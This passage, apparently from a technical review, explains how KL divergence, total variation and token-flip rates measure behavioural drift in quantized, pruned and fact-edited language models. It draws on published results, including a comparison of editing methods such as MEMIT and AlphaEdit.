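J is 1 when the drift is equal at every position and falls as it concentrates in a few. Its median was 0.38 on GSM8K and 0.75 on real Wikipedia text. The coefficient κ is the product of three ratios:

flip rate / √KL = (flip rate / TV) × (TV / average √KL) × J

The middle ratio varies only from 0.44 to 0.51. With typical values, the product is roughly 1.00 × 0.47 × 0.38 = 0.18 on GSM8K and 1.24 × 0.47 × 0.75 = 0.44 on Wikipedia text. A KL of 0.01 nats therefore corresponds to about 1.8% changed tokens on GSM8K and 4.4% on Wikipedia text. J accounted for 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the coefficient.

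Total variation avoids the problem because it is proportional to the shift at every position, so no square root is needed after averaging. Hellinger distance has the same advantage if one averages it position by position. Jensen–Shannon divergence has a fixed range but, like KL, grows with the square of a small shift, so it doesn't avoid the problem. Across the model-corpus pairs, the conversion to flips varied 1.3-fold for total variation, 1.5-fold for Hellinger distance, 3.6-fold for the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence and 4.0-fold for the square root of KL.

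### What total variation guarantees

The ratio was near one in the models Felicio tested, but it may not be in others. For any intervention, if the top token changes at a position, the total variation there must be at least half the reference model's probability margin.

To prove the bound, suppose the top token was A, with a lead of at least δ over every other token, and is now B. B must close that lead to overtake A, so the probability A loses plus the probability B gains must be at least δ. Total variation (TV) equals the sum of all the losses, and also the sum of all the gains, so neither A's loss nor B's gain can exceed it. Therefore δ ≤ 2 × TV.

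At position 1 of the example, the margin is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.1. The actual value is 0.15, and the top token did change. At position 2, the margin is 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84, so a flip requires at least 0.42. The actual value is 0.10, so the top token could not have changed. Reaching the minimum does not guarantee a flip, since a total variation of 0.15 at position 1 could also have come from A gaining probability.

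Over a whole text, the guarantee limits the flip rate, but not tightly:

flip rate ≤ (share of positions with a margin below h) + 2 × TV / h

The limit holds for any margin threshold h. Take h = 0.2, and suppose the average total variation is 0.01 and 5% of positions have a margin below h. All of those positions could flip. Each of the others needs a total variation of at least 0.1 to flip, and at most 10% of positions can have that much when the average is 0.01. The limit is therefore 15%, whereas a ratio of flips to average total variation near one would give about 1%. Felicio confirmed the guarantee at all 2.76 million flipped positions in the relevant part of the data, and the median altered model had 16% of the flips the limit allows.

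The ratio is near one because of how margins are distributed. When only two tokens compete at a position, with probabilities p and 1 − p, moving the margin by a small amount Δ produces a total variation of about p(1 − p)Δ. This is largest near a tie and shrinks as p approaches 1. Its integral over all margins, with constant density ρ, is ½ρΔ, which equals the flip rate derived above.

Real text departs from this in two ways. Wide margins are rarer than a constant density would imply, which lowers total variation relative to flips. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises total variation. The two effects largely cancel, because text with many plausible next words has more of both. Felicio's simulation, which added random noise to the reference models' logits, reproduced the measured ratios with a median error of 3.2%. This supports the explanation but also suggests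 that the ratio depends on interventions acting much like random noise.

### Comparing drift between reports

To see how much the choice of measure matters, Felicio compared every pair of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. A measure misordered a pair if it gave the model with more flips the smaller drift score. KL misordered 0.2% of pairs within one model and corpus, 8.1% across corpora for the same model, and 10.8% across models and corpora. For total variation, the figures were 0.0%, 0.7% and 1.3%.

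KL is therefore a good way to rank several compressed versions of one model on one text. Results from Nikolić and colleagues suggest that KL can also rank versions by changes in whole answers, though less dependably. Among 17 lightly compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the rank correlation between KL on Wikipedia text and the number of correctness flips on other benchmarks was 0.94. For 16 versions of Devstral, it was 0.55.

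Comparing KL values from different publications is much riskier. The developers of llama.cpp warn that their numbers aren't directly comparable with other projects' because they depend on implementation details. KL values also depend on the test text. *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, by localbench, uses about 250,000 tokens of chats, code, tool calls, scientific questions, non-Latin scripts and long documents. Its KL values are higher than the 0.01 to 0.03 often quoted for the q4_K_M format, which localbench attributes to harder and longer inputs. The benchmark also truncates the distributions, keeping each model's 40 most probable tokens and assigning a low probability to any that appear in only one list. A reader can't tell from two KL values how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from such choices. However, localbench also publishes the share of positions where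 the top token stayed the same, which gives the flip rate without a conversion from KL.

Total variation isn't automatically comparable either. The ratio near one applies when both measures refer to the same set of choices, which they didn't in the PIQA test of Teuken-7B described earlier. Even a correctly converted flip rate is only a count of changed choices, and compression methods with equal drift can lose very different amounts of accuracy.

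### Failed predictions and untested interventions

Felicio registered five predictions about a new corpus of Python solutions before generating it, first for three models and then for five more. All eight models came from the original study, so only the text was new. The exponent stayed near ½ for all eight, and the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. The registered range for that ratio was 0.76 to 1.29, so the narrow spread of the results is more informative than the fact that they fell within the range.

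The three other predictions concerned the details of the KL conversion, and each failed for at least half the models. Felicio expected every perturbation family to stay within 5.5% of a common KL curve, but this failed in all eight models, with departures of up to 43%. κ could not be predicted from J to within 15% in five models, and the ratio of total variation to the averaged √KL fell outside its expected range in four. The 5.5% criterion was probably too strict, since only 38% of the original model-corpus pairs would have met it. Still, the typical departure on code was three times as large as before. KL seems to need recalibrating for each kind of text and, on code, for each compression method too.

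A further registered test used three models from outside the study, including copies compressed with widely used software instead of a simulation. The ratio of flips to total variation was in the expected band for 37 of the 38 copies. However, the median ratio for Mistral-Nemo on code was 0.91, below the registered minimum of 0.99, and Granite narrowly missed the same minimum. When Felicio used one corpus to predict flips on another, the median errors were 9.5% to 15.6% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL. Total variation missed the 10% target for one model.

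Some evidence suggests that the ratio also holds for differences larger than those caused by compression. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model keeps those it would have chosen. Felicio tested 20 pairs in which the draft was a separate, smaller model from the same family as the larger one. Total variation predicted how often the two models' top tokens differed, with an average error of 3.6%. However, all the tests used GSM8K, where the ratio is closest to one.

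Deleting layers can cause large drift while changing few predictions. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that assigns probabilities to a short list of named options. On questions like those in its training data, the median ratio of flips to total variation was 0.92 when they rounded the weights but 0.07 when they deleted layers. With seven layers deleted, the model's average confidence fell from 92% to 35%, yet most of its choices stayed the same. Halving all the logits at position 2 of the example has a similar effect. It turns (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) into (0.68, 0.18, 0.14), a total variation of 0.22, without changing the order of the tokens.

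Felicio's 24 copies with layers removed had stayed close to the common curve. Laya may have differed because its final scoring step used the output of a layer it was never trained on. Khan and Tiwari expected a ratio below 0.6 on unfamiliar questions but found 1.83 for rounding. They suspect narrow margins were the cause, since 59% of the unfamiliar questions had a margin under 1 nat, compared with 4% of the familiar ones, but they didn't test this separately. These results show that a ratio near one isn't a general property of total variation, but they don't overturn the finding for language models, because Laya is one small model with a few options to choose from.

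Even quantization doesn't always behave like random noise. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. It treats quantization as normally distributed noise on the margin between two answers. In all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, this assumption predicted more flips than occurred. For ordinary language models acting as judges, it predicted too few in two of six cases. In one of those cases, 37.6% of the judgments changed, compared with a predicted 23.6%, because the judge reversed decisions with margins three to five times the typical size of the noise.

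Felicio's study covers compression and random perturbation but includes no edited or steered models. Felicio writes that anyone using the conversion for fine-tuning or adapters such as LoRA must check it first. For edits made with AlphaEdit, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a total variation of 0.561 and a flip rate of 0.566 on unrelated prompts worded like the edit.

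The derivation is more doubtful for steering, which adds the same vector at every token and may push many margins in the same direction. Steering will cause more flips than predicted if it mostly favours runners-up, but it can move a lot of probability without causing any flips if it mostly favours tokens that already rank first. For a new kind of intervention, counting the flips directly is safer and takes the same passes through both models as computing total variation.

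## How can predictions change while accuracy stays the same?

Suppose a reference model answers 700 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. After compression, 60 right answers become wrong, 55 wrong answers become right, and 25 wrong answers change to other wrong answers.

| | Altered model right | Altered model wrong, same answer | Altered model wrong, new answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
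| Reference model right | 640 | 0 | 60 | 700 |
| Reference model wrong | 55 | 220 | 25 | 300 |
| Total | 695 | 220 | 85 | 1,000 |

The change in accuracy is the difference between the gains and the losses, while correctness flips are their sum:

accuracy change = (wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong) / N = (55 − 60) / 1,000 = −0.5 points

correctness flips = (55 + 60) / 1,000 = 11.5%

Including the 25 changes from one wrong answer to another, 14% of the answers changed, but accuracy fell only from 70% to 69.5%. An altered model that made five new errors and did not change the other 995 answers would have the same accuracy.

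### How much two models can disagree

If we know only the two models' accuracies, a and b, the correctness flips must satisfy

|a − b| ≤ correctness flips ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

Flips are at their lower limit when all the changes go in one direction. A question counts as a flip only if exactly one of the models gets it wrong, so flips can't exceed the two models' combined errors, which gives an upper limit of (1 − a) + (1 − b). Flips also can't exceed the models' combined right answers, a + b, which is the tighter limit when the average accuracy is below 50%.

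Watson-Daniels and colleagues give the example of a classifier with 90% accuracy and a replacement with 91%. In the best case, the replacement keeps every right answer and corrects errors on 1% of the examples, so the two disagree on 1%. In the worst case, the replacement corrects the old model's errors on all 10% of the examples it got wrong but makes new errors on another 9%, so the two disagree on 19%.

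*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proves that the total share of changed answers, including changes from one wrong answer to another, also can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because two models can't give different answers to a question that both get right. In the 1,000-question example, anything from 0.5% to 60.5% of the answers could have changed. Two models with 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of questions, but on a hard benchmark, where error rates are high, accuracy guarantees very little agreement.

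Equally accurate models can also disagree substantially in practice. The same paper describes training an image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with different random starting weights and data orders. The versions averaged about 91.7% accuracy, so two of them could have disagreed on up to almost 17% of the images, and they disagreed on 8%.

### Flips in compressed language models

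Dutta and colleagues made the same point about compressed language models in 2024. Accuracy changed by 0% to 2% under their six quantization schemes, while correctness flips reached 13.6%. Only the scheme that stored the weights in 8 bits and left the activations at 16 had almost no flips. Its accuracy was too close to the others' to show how much better it had preserved the model's behaviour.

They found a similar pattern when they removed the last layers of Llama-2-13B one by one. Flips on MMLU rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, even in the early stages, when accuracy had hardly changed. The first layers they removed therefore did affect the model's answers, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

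Harder benchmarks had more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, which is easier. On tasks where the model writes out its answer, flips ranged from 12% to 30% on GSM8K and from 2% to 4% on TriviaQA. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. The length of GSM8K solutions probably contributes too, because each step is another chance for a changed token to alter the final number.

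On MMLU, the rank correlation between KL divergence and correctness flips was 0.981, so the two measures ranked the compressed models in nearly the same order. This is good evidence that KL tracks how many answers change, but not that it tracks damage, because correctness flips also include answers that went from wrong to right.

Gains and losses can also cancel in perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the words of a text. If one word's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's falls from 0.4 to 0.2, perplexity stays the same. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization changed the log probabilities of words in Wikipedia text much as symmetric random noise would. Noise in the logits lowers the average log probability, so they go slightly too far when they argue that any amount of such noise leaves perplexity unchanged. But this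 drop, like KL, grows only with the square of the noise, so perplexity is still much less sensitive to small changes than flips are.

To see whether flips matter to users when accuracy stays the same, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 score the models' answers to MT-Bench on a ten-point scale. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards. They conclude that models with many flips write noticeably worse answers. However, the compression scheme with almost no flips also lowered the score by 0.21, and another scheme raised Llama-2-13B-chat's score by 0.35. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's judgments, but the same noise could explain part of the losses.

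They also read the 70B model's answers. For example, when asked for only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included books from 1954. They picked ten such cases from about 30 and acknowledge that the comparison is subjective. The cases show that a compressed model can make obvious new mistakes while its MMLU accuracy stays within 1% of the original's, but they don't show how much worse it is overall.

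### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

It is surprising that accuracy falls so little, since a model that does well on a test has more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct. With four options, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer corrects it only a third of the time.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance by the margin, which is the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B-chat had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer when the margin is narrow, and 4-bit quantization changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones.

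Suppose a model with these rates of change starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 30 of them (5.0%) and changes 53 of its 400 wrong answers (13.2%). If a third of the 53 become right, it gains 18, and accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If wrong answers changed at the same 5.0% rate as right ones, it would gain only 7, and accuracy would fall by 2.3 points. In this example, the difference in margins therefore removes about half the expected loss.

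Dutta and colleagues note that the share of changed wrong answers that become right is usually above a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. This makes sense because small disturbances mostly swap a model's first and second choices, and the second choice is presumably right more often than an option picked at random. If half of the 53 changed wrong answers became right, accuracy would fall by only about 0.4 points. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, 57% would have to become right.

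These changes need not balance, though. When Dutta and colleagues applied an 8-bit scheme called SmoothQuant to Yi-34B-chat, 36.4% of the right answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones changed. If the original model got more than about 60% of the questions right, its accuracy must have fallen, even if every changed wrong answer became right. As the disturbance grows, the answers depend less on what the model learned, and accuracy approaches the level of guessing.

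Evidence from other kinds of classifiers also suggests that changes concentrate on uncertain cases. In the image-classifier experiments, the retrained models disagreed more often on images they had misclassified, although they also disagreed on some they had classified correctly. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared the set of examples on which nearly equally accurate models disagree with the set whose predictions change after retraining on updated data. The first set often contained most of the second, so a developer can partly anticipate which predictions an update will change.

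If the reference model was close to guessing, an answer that flips between right and wrong doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost or gained knowledge. It is much stronger evidence of damage when the reference model favored the right answer by a wide margin and the changed model gets it wrong.

### Correctness agreement

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose to measure what stays the same. Their correctness agreement is the share of questions that both the reference model and the altered model answer correctly, which is 640 out of 1,000, or 64%, in the example above. It is related to correctness flips by

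correctness flips = a + b − 2 × correctness agreement

If two models both have 60% accuracy, their correctness agreement (the share of questions both answer correctly) can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The share of flips, or questions that only one of them answers correctly, correspondingly ranges from 80% down to zero.

Correctness agreement is hard to interpret without the models' accuracies. A model with 30% accuracy that doesn't change scores only 30%, while the classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy score at least 81%. Dividing by the number of questions the reference model got right may be clearer. In the 1,000-question example, the altered model kept 640 of the reference model's 700 right answers, or 91%.

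Rababah and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to between 2 and 8 bits. Their main example is Vicuna-7B on WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model decides which of two things a sentence refers to. Its accuracy was 52% before and after 6-bit quantization, but its correctness agreement, the share of questions it answered correctly both times, was only 29.4%. This implies that about 45% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

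That is less dramatic than it sounds, because 52% accuracy is barely better than guessing between two options. Two unrelated models with 52% accuracy would both be right on 27% of the questions and would flip on 50%. There wasn't much consistent behaviour for quantization to preserve.

The comparison also seems flawed. The implied flip rate for Vicuna-7B on WinoGrande is almost the same at 8 bits (46%) as at 2 bits (47%), although 2-bit quantization disturbs a model far more. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.2% with 8-bit quantization and only slightly further, to 62.8%, with 2-bit. Since 8-bit quantization usually changes very little, Rababah and colleagues probably tested the unquantized models under different conditions from the quantized ones. If so, some of the disagreement comes from the testing, not quantization.

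For Mistral-7B on ARC, the paper also gets a flip rate of 31.8% by subtracting from 100% the 68.2% of questions that both models answered correctly. But that 31.8% includes questions both models got wrong. The reported accuracies, 80.8% and 71.0%, imply that exactly one model was right on 15.4% of questions. The paper's proof that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal answers is sound, but we can't learn much from its measurements about how many answers quantization changes.

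### Does more drift mean worse performance?

Models that drift more might still tend to perform worse, even if drift can leave accuracy unchanged. Nikolić and colleagues tested this on 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, which specialises in code. The versions came from several publishers and ranged from about 2 to 6 bits per weight for Qwen and from about 2 to nearly 10 for Devstral. For each version, they measured KL divergence from the original model on Wikipedia text and averaged the version's scores on benchmarks of coding, tool use, instruction following, mathematics and, for Devstral, general knowledge.

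They divided each group by KL into a mild range (their "silent zone") and a severe range (their "lossy zone"). The table gives rank correlations with KL. A negative value means versions with more drift tended to have lower scores or a smaller share of gains among their flips.

| Correlation of KL with | Versions included | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
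| Average score | Severe range | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Average score | Mild range | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Share of flips that are gains | All | −0.70 | −0.86 |
| Share of flips that are gains | Mild range | −0.14 | −0.41 |

Across all versions, more drift was clearly associated with lower scores. Most of this correlation came from heavily compressed versions that had drifted far and lost a lot of ability. In the mild range, which contains the versions people are most likely to use, neither group showed a statistically significant correlation between KL and average score.

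Nikolić and colleagues explain the result by separating the number of flips from their direction:

accuracy change = correctness flips × (2f − 1)

Here f is the share of flips that are gains. In the 1,000-question example, f is 55/115, or 0.478, so the change is 11.5% × (−0.043), or −0.5 points. In the mild range, KL was correlated with the number of flips but had no significant correlation with f on the combined benchmarks. More drift was clearly associated with a lower f only when the severe range was included.

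A likely reason is that mild compression mostly changes answers chosen by a small margin, where gains and losses roughly cancel. Severe compression also changes confident answers, which are more often right, so most of the additional changes are losses. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the margins that Dutta and colleagues measured.

The lack of a significant correlation in the mild range is partly a product of how the range was defined, because Nikolić and colleagues chose each group's KL cutoff so that the correlation between KL and scores below it wouldn't be significant. To avoid this circularity, they repeated the analysis on versions that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, and found similarly weak correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But restricting scores to a narrow band leaves little variation for KL to predict, which tends to weaken any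 correlation. When they also included versions that lost up to 2% of the original's score for Devstral and 2.5% for Qwen, the correlations became significant again (−0.41 and −0.55).

The samples are also small. With only 16 or 17 versions in the mild range, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to reach significance, so a moderate relation could easily go unnoticed.

Benchmark noise makes small differences in accuracy even harder to predict. Suppose each of the 115 flips in the 1,000-question example was equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The standard deviation of the difference between gains and losses would be √115, or about 11 questions, which is 1.1 percentage points. An observed loss of 0.5 points would be almost no evidence of which model was better. We could therefore reasonably conclude that KL is a poor guide to small differences in accuracy between lightly compressed models, but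 not that drift has no effect on those differences.

Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants of the drift measure, including the median and 99th percentile of KL, perplexity ratios, longer texts and the share of positions with the same top token. None was significantly correlated with the average score in the mild range. They didn't test total variation, but it probably wouldn't have correlated any better, since it closely tracks the share of changed top tokens.

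They also computed KL on the models' own responses to individual problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In five lightly compressed versions of Qwen, the typical KL was slightly higher on failed responses than on successful ones, by 8% to 22%.

To test whether KL could at least help choose between two models, the researchers paired one compressed version with each of the five others and looked at the 163 to 190 problems per pair that only one version solved. The version with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it only 42.3% to 49.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance. However, the same version appears in all five pairs, so the tests aren't independent. If that version were unusually good at programming for its drift, all five results would be affected. The shared version also came from ByteShape, a company with which all four researchers are affiliated.

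The effect of drift on accuracy may also depend on the task. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that drift is less harmful in programming, where many different programs can solve the same problem, than in mathematics, where an early change can spoil the rest of a solution. Their evidence is mixed. In the mild range, higher KL correlated with lower scores on a visual version of GSM8K when Qwen could reason before answering (−0.51), but not on ordinary GSM8K (0.11 for Qwen and −0.05 for Devstral).

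The Qwen versions with more drift tended to score higher on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.39 across all 28. The original model often started reasoning instead of giving only the letter of its answer, as instructed, so the scoring program couldn't find an answer. Some of the compressed versions may have scored higher only because they followed the format more often, without any gain in ability. Nikolić and colleagues left these scores out of the average for Qwen.

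Felicio reports a more extreme case from the study of drift and token flips discussed earlier. Two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One was made with magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, and lost 33.3 points of accuracy. The other was made with Wanda, which also uses the typical size of each weight's inputs, and gained 4.8 points.

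Part of the explanation may be that some tokens matter more than others. Replacing "so" with "therefore" counts as one changed token, as does replacing a 7 with a 9, but only the second change can ruin a solution. Another part may be that Felicio measured KL and token flips under teacher forcing, which can't show whether a model recovers from its mistakes. Magnitude pruning may have made the model worse at recovering, which would lower its accuracy when it writes its own solutions.

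The case doesn't show whether the two versions had similar numbers of correctness flips. By the limits given above, the version that lost 33.3 points must have flipped at least 33.3% of its answers, while the other may have flipped as few as 4.8%. The same share of changed tokens may therefore have led to very different numbers of changed answers, as well as opposite changes in accuracy. Felicio doesn't give the number of questions or an error margin for the comparison, so the gain of 4.8 points could be partly noise. The loss of 33.3 points is too large to dismiss in the same way.

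### When the old answers matter

Some systems need the altered model to produce exactly the same output as the original. Felicio's examples are stored outputs that a system reuses, tests that compare a new version's output with the old one's, and speculative decoding. For these purposes, a correction is as disruptive as a new error, so the relevant measure is the number of changed outputs.

In other cases, people depend on individual predictions. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that clinicians use risk models when choosing treatments, so an update that improves average accuracy can still change a particular patient's treatment. A hospital may still want the more accurate model, but reviewing the patients whose predictions changed would be sensible.

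New errors may also do more harm than corrections do good, especially if people have learned which answers they can trust. Suppose a new error does twice as much harm as a correction does good. In the 1,000-question example, the altered model then does net harm equivalent to losing 2 × 60 − 55 = 65 corrections, although it gets only five fewer questions right. This calculation requires separate counts of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes, because neither the change in accuracy nor the total number of flips is enough on its own.

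Accuracy can be sufficient when nobody relies on the old answers. Dutta and colleagues accept that distance metrics may be unnecessary if the benchmark closely resembles the task the model will perform. For example, a company that wants to start sorting customer emails automatically, and has a large labelled sample of them, can reasonably choose the most accurate model it can afford, because it has no previous behaviour to preserve. There is also little reason to preserve the answers of a reference model that is usually wrong.

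For an edit to one fact, by contrast, even a corrected answer to an unrelated question is a side effect.

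## What does drift show about models with edited facts?

Most research on editing has looked for side effects with two tests that score only the edited model, by comparing its predictions with answers stored in a dataset. Neither test measures drift on unrelated prompts, which seems the natural way to look for side effects.

One edit in CounterFact changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The answer to a neighbouring prompt, "The native language of Montesquieu is", should not change. In the stored-answer test, the edited model passes if it produces the dataset's answer, "French". For longer answers, some researchers require the exact string, while others measure the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing. In the contrastive test, the model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English", the edit's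 new answer for Darrieux.

Suppose the edit changes the model's predictions for Montesquieu as follows.

| Next token | Reference model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| English | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| All others | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The altered model passes both tests, because "French" is still the most probable token and so more probable than "English". But with random sampling it now answers "English" 35% of the time instead of 1%. Top-1 overlap doesn't detect this change either, but the total variation is 0.50, and the KL divergence is 0.60 nats if we treat the other tokens as one.

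A model can pass the contrastive test after its answer has changed. If it gave "Latin" a probability of 0.60, "French" 0.20 and "English" 0.10, it would usually answer "Latin" but still pass. The test is good at detecting the spread of the inserted answer, but it often misses other changes.

Passing the contrastive test also doesn't show that the model knew the fact. Liu and colleagues checked this with 2,000 prompts from MCF (Multi-CounterFact), a version of CounterFact for making many edits at once. Before any edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own response agreed with the stored answer on 51% of the prompts, and on those it passed the test 97.6% of the time. On the other 49%, it passed 81.2% of the time. They attribute these passes to the model preferring some phrases over others regardless of the question. Partial knowledge could also explain some of them, since a model may assign French a higher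 probability than English for someone with a French name without being sure of the answer.

### Neighbourhood KL and harder prompts

In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed neighbourhood KL divergence, the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' next-token distributions, averaged over CounterFact's neighbouring prompts. They also introduced CounterFact+, which makes these prompts harder by putting the edit in front of each one, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The answer should still be French, but the prompt now contains the name the edit applies to.

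They made one edit at a time, using ROME, MEMIT and FT-L, a form of fine-tuning that updates a single layer and limits how much each weight can change. The table gives their results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with KL values in millionths.

| Method | Contrastive score, CounterFact | Contrastive score, CounterFact+ | KL, CounterFact | KL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% | 0 | 0 |
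| FT-L | 79% | 54% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 0.92 | 9.9 |

The harder prompts lowered even the unedited model's score, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent words in the prompt. The fair comparison is therefore with the unedited model on the same prompts. Compared this way, MEMIT lowered the score by 1 point on the ordinary prompts and 23 on the harder ones, ROME by 4 and 30, and FT-L by 4 and 9. KL needs no such correction, because it already compares the two models on the same prompt. From the ordinary prompts to the harder ones, it rose about 11-fold for MEMIT, 5-fold for ROME and 1.6-fold for FT-L.

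MEMIT had the fewest side effects on the ordinary prompts, and FT-L had the fewest on the harder ones. But FT-L's edits carry over less well to paraphrases of the edited fact, so this result doesn't make it the better editor. The ranking can also depend on which of the two measures is used. On the harder prompts with GPT-2 XL, FT-L had the better contrastive score (38% against 32%), but MEMIT had a slightly lower KL (9.0 against 9.5 millionths).

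The published KL values are too small to fit the definition. On the harder prompts, ROME changed the average gap between the correct token's probability and the inserted token's from 0.11 to −0.12. A change of 0.23 requires an average total variation of at least 0.115. By Pinsker's inequality, KL is at least twice the square of total variation, so the average KL must have been at least 0.026 nats, more than a thousand times the published value of 0.000018. The software may have averaged the terms of the KL formula over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of adding them up. In that case, the true value would be about 0.9 nats and the comparisons between methods would still hold, but the published values can't be compared with those from other studies.

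### Weakening the protection for other facts

Liu and colleagues tested the measures by making edits with progressively less protection for unrelated facts. They used MEMIT, whose constant λ sets the weight of the penalty for changing a layer's outputs on other facts. They reduced λ in steps from 100 times its usual value of 15,000 to a hundredth of that value. At each setting, they made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch. These are the results on MCF.

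| λ | Contrastive score | Exact match with stored answer | KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 21.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 22.2% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 23.8% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 23.4% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 23.1% | 0.539 | 74.3% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 23.0% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

As protection went from strongest to weakest, the contrastive score fell by only 2.6 points, while KL rose 37-fold and top-1 overlap fell by 21 points. At the usual setting, the edits changed the most probable token on almost a quarter of the neighbouring prompts. Someone who saw only the contrastive score, 1.6 points below the unedited model's, could easily have concluded that the edits had almost no side effects. The exact-match score was higher after the edits than before at every setting.

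The mismatch was greater on ZsRE, where only a third of the stored answers matched the unedited model's responses. Under the weakest protection, KL reached 1.03 nats and the most probable token stayed the same on only 29.4% of the questions. Yet the model correctly predicted 42.9% of the stored-answer tokens under teacher forcing, up from 38.5%.

The case against the contrastive test is weaker on the other two models. As λ fell over the same range, the score dropped from 85.5% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 77.8% to 68.4% on GPT-2 XL, and it ranked the settings in the same order as KL did. Even on Llama, it put most of the settings in the right order. A narrow range of scores is fine if they are precise enough to tell the settings apart, but these scores come without error margins. The contrastive test can clearly detect drift, but how strongly its score responds varies a lot between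 models.

### Ten editing methods

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editing methods on the same two datasets, again with 2,000 edits in one batch. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "Edit success" is the share of edits that gave the intended new answer.

| Method | Edit success, MCF | Contrastive score, MCF | KL, MCF | Top-1 overlap, MCF | KL, ZsRE | Top-1 overlap, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
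| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 0.09 | 97.7% | 1.75 | 53.1% |
| RECT | 96.8% | 87.9% | 0.42 | 76.9% | 0.58 | 46.6% |
| PRUNE | 97.5% | 87.8% | 0.43 | 76.8% | 0.59 | 46.2% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 0.43 | 76.8% | 0.59 | 46.0% |
| NAMET | 97.4% | 87.7% | 0.43 | 76.8% | 0.61 | 44.1% |
| EMMET | 99.8% | 87.3% | 0.54 | 74.4% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 0.63 | 71.2% | 0.92 | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 99.0% | 84.1% | 1.09 | 62.4% | 2.19 | 13.8% |
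| PMET | 99.2% | 83.9% | 1.15 | 61.2% | 2.29 | 13.1% |
| RLEdit | 57.8% | 49.2% | 5.62 | 2.6% | 3.51 | 1.7% |

WISE drifted least on MCF, but it also made few of the edits. The unedited model already gave the new answer on 7.6% of the edits, and WISE raised this only to 18.0%. A method that does nothing has no drift, so drift is informative only for methods that succeed at editing.

The choice of test can change how MEMIT and AlphaEdit compare. On MCF, their contrastive scores differ by half a point, and AlphaEdit matches the stored answers slightly more often (24.1% against 23.4%). But AlphaEdit drifts clearly more, with a KL of 0.63 against MEMIT's 0.43 on MCF and 0.92 against 0.59 on ZsRE. MEMIT was also slightly more successful at making the edits, so its lower drift did not come from editing less.

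This is surprising because AlphaEdit's design should prevent such changes. It replaces MEMIT's penalty with a projection that removes from the weight change any direction that a sample of other facts uses strongly, which should keep the layer's outputs for those facts almost the same. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the projection removes only a few dozen directions and leaves almost every weight change as it was. Switching it off made little difference, and most of AlphaEdit's protection came from an ordinary penalty on the size of the weight change. A stronger projection protected other facts better but made more edits fail.

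MEMIT's advantage seems to depend on making all the edits in one batch. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama one after another, MEMIT's edit success was 48.0% and its specificity 52.5%, compared with 99.8% and 73.3% for AlphaEdit.

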